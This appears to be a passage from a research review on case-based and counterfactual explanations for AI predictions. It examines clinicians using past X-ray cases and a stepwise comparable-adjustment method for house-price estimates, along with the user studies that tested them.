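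Knowledge also helps a doctor decide when to ignore the cases. In the study that used past X-rays, one patient had a type of fracture that is hard to see on an ordinary X-ray, and the most similar past patients had no fracture. A doctor who knows that X-rays easily miss this type might order a more detailed scan, while one who doesn't might be reassured by the past cases. In another example, the patient had no fracture but the most similar past patient did, which could have led to an unnecessary scan. Experts can still disagree about the value of a case, as the specialists who rated the bronchiolitis printouts did.

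### Whether experts gain more

Research on AI advice in general suggests the opposite pattern. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. The table covers the studies that compared how much AI advice improved the performance of experts and non-experts.

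| Who improved more with AI advice | Studies |
|---|---|
| Non-experts | 6 |
| Experts | 2 |
| Both about equally | 9 |

Gaube and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in an experiment with annotated X-rays, which Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. Annotations made 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors significantly more accurate (p = 0.042), but the effect on the accuracy of 106 radiologists was not significant (p = 0.12). These two p-values alone don't show that the groups responded differently.

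Experts could still benefit more than non-experts from opposing cases. A non-expert can make up for missing knowledge by accepting good advice, but cannot simply accept two cases that support different diagnoses. Consistent with this, one study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts. Two others found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

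The claim that experts gain more from opposing evidence is therefore plausible, but the direct evidence comes from two experiments by one research group, each with 16 doctors. Only one experiment used past cases, and its specialists were less accurate than its residents to begin with.

### How prescribers used similar patients

Doctors can benefit from an opposing case only if they look at it properly, and busy clinicians may not. In *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) watched eight doctors and eight pharmacists from British oncology departments check prescriptions with a mock-up of an AI system. Each participant thought aloud while deciding whether to accept ten recommendations, some of which were wrong. The system used five types of explanation, including descriptions of similar patients.

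According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the prescribers made two main kinds of error. They skipped explanations that seemed uninteresting, repetitive, irrelevant or too slow to use. They also misapplied explanations by misunderstanding them or using them only to confirm what they already thought. Naiseh and colleagues counted an error only if it occurred with all five types of explanation, so prescribers must also have made these errors with explanations that showed similar patients. The study doesn't show whether they made them more or less often with these than with the other four types.

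Someone who wants confirmation can easily find it in a similar patient with the same outcome. The orthopaedists always saw two such cases, and an opposing case would not have affected anyone who stopped reading after those two. In design sessions with eight other doctors, Naiseh and colleagues developed ways to get people to engage with explanations, such as presenting alternatives that challenge their habits and asking them to confirm a decision before it takes effect.

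A later study with 41 medical practitioners, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2023), compared four types of explanation for chemotherapy prescriptions. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that participants found similar patients and counterfactual explanations easier to understand than the other two types, which described the system's general logic or the reasons for a particular recommendation. But explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendations without helping them identify the wrong ones.

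### What a larger trial would need

Cabitza and colleagues estimate that researchers would need about 6,000 diagnoses to detect an overall improvement as small as the one they observed with past X-rays. For specialists, they estimate 320, but this relies on the same effect size as the estimate of one avoided mistake in six.

Larger experiments are feasible. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays, for a total of 6,800 diagnoses. The study compared an AI system without explanations with three versions that explained their predictions in text, heatmaps or both, and found that text explanations led to over-reliance on the AI. A similar experiment could test past cases by showing some doctors one case for each diagnosis, having others simply look again, and giving a third group an AI diagnosis.

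*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a study that makes part of this comparison. They were still collecting data in 2025. Clinicians and medical students diagnose five patients with a single AI recommendation for each, then five others with arguments for two rival diagnoses. The study uses written arguments rather than past cases. Everyone receives the single recommendations first, so any improvement with the rival arguments could be due to practice.

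## House prices: adjusting for the differences between cases

A doctor who compares a patient with a past one has to judge how much each difference matters. Property valuers must do the same when they price a home from recent sales, but they put a price on each difference. If a comparable home has one bathroom fewer than the home they are valuing, they add the value of a bathroom to its sale price.

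*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turns this practice into a way of explaining an AI system's estimates. The method is meant for query cases with no close match in the archive. If the most similar house is much larger and closer to the city, its price is a poor guide to how the system would price the query house.

Case-based reasoning has always included adjustment, because the reasoner must revise an old solution that doesn't quite fit the new case. A program can learn to make these adjustments with the case difference heuristic, which Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2021) describe in *Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features*. The heuristic attributes the difference between two cases' solutions to the difference between their problems. If two homes differ only in that one has a garage, and the one with the garage sold for $20,000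 more, the program learns to add $20,000 for a garage. Case-based explanations usually leave the adjustment to the reader.

### Comparing houses feature by feature

Readers try to adjust for the differences between cases. *EUCA* interviewed 32 laypeople in 2019 about AI tools for four tasks, including estimating the price of a house they wanted to sell. Participants chose and ranked printed cards, each showing one type of explanation. They understood similar examples immediately but had to match up the features themselves.

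Several participants asked for help comparing the cases. One wanted their own house in a column beside the others, as in a product comparison. Another, who was considering a diabetes prediction, didn't want to read through other people's records and asked for a table with the important features highlighted. Some participants were confused when similar examples had different predictions. But when asked how to raise a house's price by renovating, one participant chose only the opposite-outcome card, because they couldn't tell from the others what to do.

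People may not benefit from the displays they ask for. In the blood-alcohol experiment, a similarity table had no significant advantage over the bare case. *LEAFAGE* (Adhikari, Tax and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar result with houses. Participants imagined they were looking for a house to buy, using an AI system that classed each house's value as low or high. One type of explanation was a pair of tables, each listing the five most similar houses from one class. Of the 114 people recruited, 86 passed the attention checks.

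| Explanation | Confidence in own decision (1 to 5) | Score for predicting the system's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.68 | 7.20 |
| Similar houses | 3.98 | 8.83 |
| Similar houses and feature importance | 3.98 | 8.56 |

Seeing similar houses made people significantly more confident than seeing feature importance or no explanation. But it did not make them significantly better than no explanation did at predicting how the system would class another house, although Adhikari and colleagues suspect that the test was too easy to show a benefit. Some participants complained that the tables held too much information. The tables showed the differences side by side, but people had to work out for themselves what each difference was worth.

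### From a comparable house to the query house

The simplest way to price the differences is to use fixed rates. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a comparable house worth $500,000 is 500 square feet smaller than the query house and three miles closer to downtown. If 1,000 square feet add $20,000 and each mile from downtown takes off $5,000, the adjusted price in thousands of dollars is

500 + (20 × 0.5) − (5 × 3) = 495

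(The paper gives $505,000, apparently because of a wrong sign.)

Fixed rates give the wrong adjustment when a feature's effect changes between the two houses' values. Suppose each mile from downtown lowers the price by $50,000 up to six miles, and by $10,000 after that. A comparable house is four miles out and the query house is nine. A program that applied the $50,000 rate to all five miles would subtract $250,000, when the right figure is $130,000.

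Zhang and colleagues therefore trace a path through the AI system's own predictions. The path starts at the comparable house, passes through hypothetical houses, and ends at one with the same features as the query house. Within step τ, the price follows a straight line:

price(x) = wτ · x + bτ

Here x is the list of features, wτ holds the rate for each feature, and bτ is a constant that makes each step start at the price where the previous one ended. The rates can change from step to step, so the path can bend where the system's predictions bend.

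Many paths connect the same two houses. The program looks for one that minimises a weighted sum of five penalties, each for breaking one of these constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | Weight for house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The price along the path matches the AI system's prediction | 1 |
| Sparsity | Few features change in each step | 10 |
| Disjointness | Each feature changes only once | 10 |
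| Monotonicity | The features and the price don't reverse direction | 1 |
| Evenness | The steps change the price by similar amounts | 1 |

The last four make the path easier to follow, but giving them more weight makes it less faithful.

### One valuation

One house in the user study was 94 years old, measured 1,620 square feet and was 8.74 miles from downtown. The AI system predicted a price of $376,800. The first comparable house had sold for $519,000. It had the same condition, building quality and number of bathrooms, but was much closer to downtown.

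| Step | Change | Effect on price | Price after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | | $519,000 |
| 1 | Living area from 1,640 to 1,620 square feet | −$21,600 | $497,400 |
| 2 | Age from 108 to 94 years | −$2,300 | $495,100 |
| 3 | Distance from downtown from 4.23 to 8.74 miles | −$131,500 | $363,600 |

The same procedure lowered the price of a second comparable house from $430,000 to $358,200. The program then averages the comparable prices, giving more weight to the houses most similar to the query house. For these two houses, the adjustment lowers the average from about $473,600 to $360,800. Someone who saw only the original prices might have thought the system's prediction was far too low.

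A reader can also question individual steps. The first one subtracts $21,600 for about 20 square feet, or roughly $1,000 per square foot. For the second comparable house, the program adds $41,800 for 470 square feet, or only $89 per square foot. Anyone who knows the property market would want to know why the two rates differ so much.

### Accuracy, ratings and effort

Zhang and colleagues compared the stepwise method with three others. The first showed plain comparables and averaged their prices, the second fitted one regression to the comparables, and the third adjusted each comparable in a single step, using rates that held near it.

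The researchers first tested the methods without human participants, using data on house prices, salaries, energy use, drug sensitivity and crop yields. The stepwise method gave the estimates closest to both the true values and the AI system's predictions, and its adjusted comparables differed least from one another.

The researchers then recruited 330 people through Prolific. Each person used one method, for either houses or salaries. After four practice cases with feedback, participants judged 20 more, each with one to four comparables. They saw the system's prediction and gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value. The researchers took the middle of the range as the person's estimate.

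People who saw the stepwise adjustments made significantly more accurate estimates than the other three groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). Those three groups did about equally well, so adjusting each comparable in a single step was no better than showing it unadjusted. The researchers analysed logarithms of the errors and standardised both tasks, so the results don't show how many dollars closer people came.

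A narrow range is an improvement only if the true value is in it or close to it. To check this, Zhang and colleagues treated each range as a bell curve and measured its height at the true value. Suppose a house sold for $370,000. A range of $340,000 to $380,000 would score more than twice as high as one of $300,000 to $420,000. If the house had sold for $400,000, the narrow range would score about a fortieth as high as the wide one. The stepwise group did best on this measure too (p < 0.0001), which suggests its members had good reason to be more precise. But the paper doesn't report how often the ranges contained the true value, so we can't tell whether people's 90% confidence was justified.

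People did better with two comparables than with one. A third made no significant difference, and with a fourth their errors increased.

No participant had to predict the AI system's output, so the only evidence that stepwise adjustments agree with the system comes from the tests without people. Every group saw comparables, so the experiment can't show whether plain comparables are better than a prediction alone. Zhang and colleagues also don't analyse separately the cases where the system was badly wrong, in which convincing steps leading to its answer could do the most harm.

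The ratings barely reflected the improvement. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to use. The paper's summary says that the stepwise group found the comparables more helpful, but the p-value of 0.041 is above the researchers' own significance threshold of 0.005.

An earlier study with 25 students suggests how people used each format. With plain comparables, they often relied on the closest one or two. Some noticed that the system had priced every comparable too low and raised their own estimates. The single adjustments made sense to students of real estate, but others wondered where the figures came from. Several students found the stepwise version overwhelming and usually kept the steps hidden. One stopped opening them after a few practice cases convinced him that the adjusted prices were right, so he couldn't have noticed a strange step like the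 $21,600 for 20 square feet.

The median session in the main study lasted 52 minutes, including the tutorial, but the paper doesn't give times for each method, so we don't know how long the steps take. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend the method to laypeople for everyday tasks.

### Whether a dissimilar house becomes as useful as a similar one

In the tests without people, all four methods predicted house prices less accurately as the comparables became less similar to the query house, although the stepwise method remained the best. But for energy use, the stepwise method's accuracy hardly depended on similarity. The researchers did not vary similarity in the experiment with 330 people, so we don't know whether people can use an adjusted dissimilar case as well as a similar one.

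There is a good reason to expect a limit. If the steps followed the AI system exactly, the adjusted price would be

sale price of comparable + (prediction for query − prediction for comparable)

which is the same as

prediction for query + (sale price of comparable − prediction for comparable)

The comparable house then adds only the system's error on that house to the prediction. In the valuation above, the system had priced the first comparable at $496,800, which was $22,200 too low. An exact path would therefore have ended at $376,800 + $22,200, or $399,000. This correction is useful if the system probably made the same error on the query house, which is more likely if the two houses are on the same street than if they are several miles apart.

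The actual path ended at $363,600, below the system's prediction instead of above it. The steps subtracted $155,400, but the system's predictions for the two houses differed by only $120,000. The path's inaccuracy was larger than the correction here.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals. One said that a very large adjustment is questionable and suggests that the comparable isn't similar enough. The third step in the valuation takes off a quarter of the sale price, so it should worry a reader by that standard. Another professional warned that the hypothetical houses have no market price, so each step based on them may add uncertainty. The professionals liked changing one feature at a time, which matched their own work. They were less concerned about monotonicity, because real adjustments go both up and down.

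### Single values and intervals

The steps are counterfactuals that begin with a real house. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested counterfactuals about house prices without any past case. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive an AI system's predictions with no explanation, with feature importance, or with one of two types of counterfactual. Both types described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. One gave a single value for each feature, such as a living area of 110 square metres, and the other gave an interval, such as 105 to 115. (These figures are invented.)

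Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses while they could see the prediction and explanation. The table compares their errors with those of people who received no explanation, in standardised units and after controlling for gender, education and age.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single values | −0.123 | 0.079 |
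| Intervals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the intervals were significantly better than no explanation. The results don't support Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other types, because the types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another and the two types of counterfactual differed by only 0.041. Single values may help almost as much as intervals, or neither may help much.

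Participants then tried to guess the system's predictions for 20 new houses. No group did significantly better than another, so the intervals may have helped people use a prediction without teaching them how the system makes one.

For the last 30 houses, people chose whether to rely on the system or make their own estimate. Those who had seen intervals chose the system significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features. People tended to make larger errors when they made their own estimates, so relying on the system more often probably helped here. But the system was equally accurate for everyone, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would have relied less on a less accurate one.

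People who saw the intervals took an average of 24.8 minutes to finish the whole experiment, compared with 25.0 for those who saw single values and 23.6 for those who saw no explanation. These differences were not significant.
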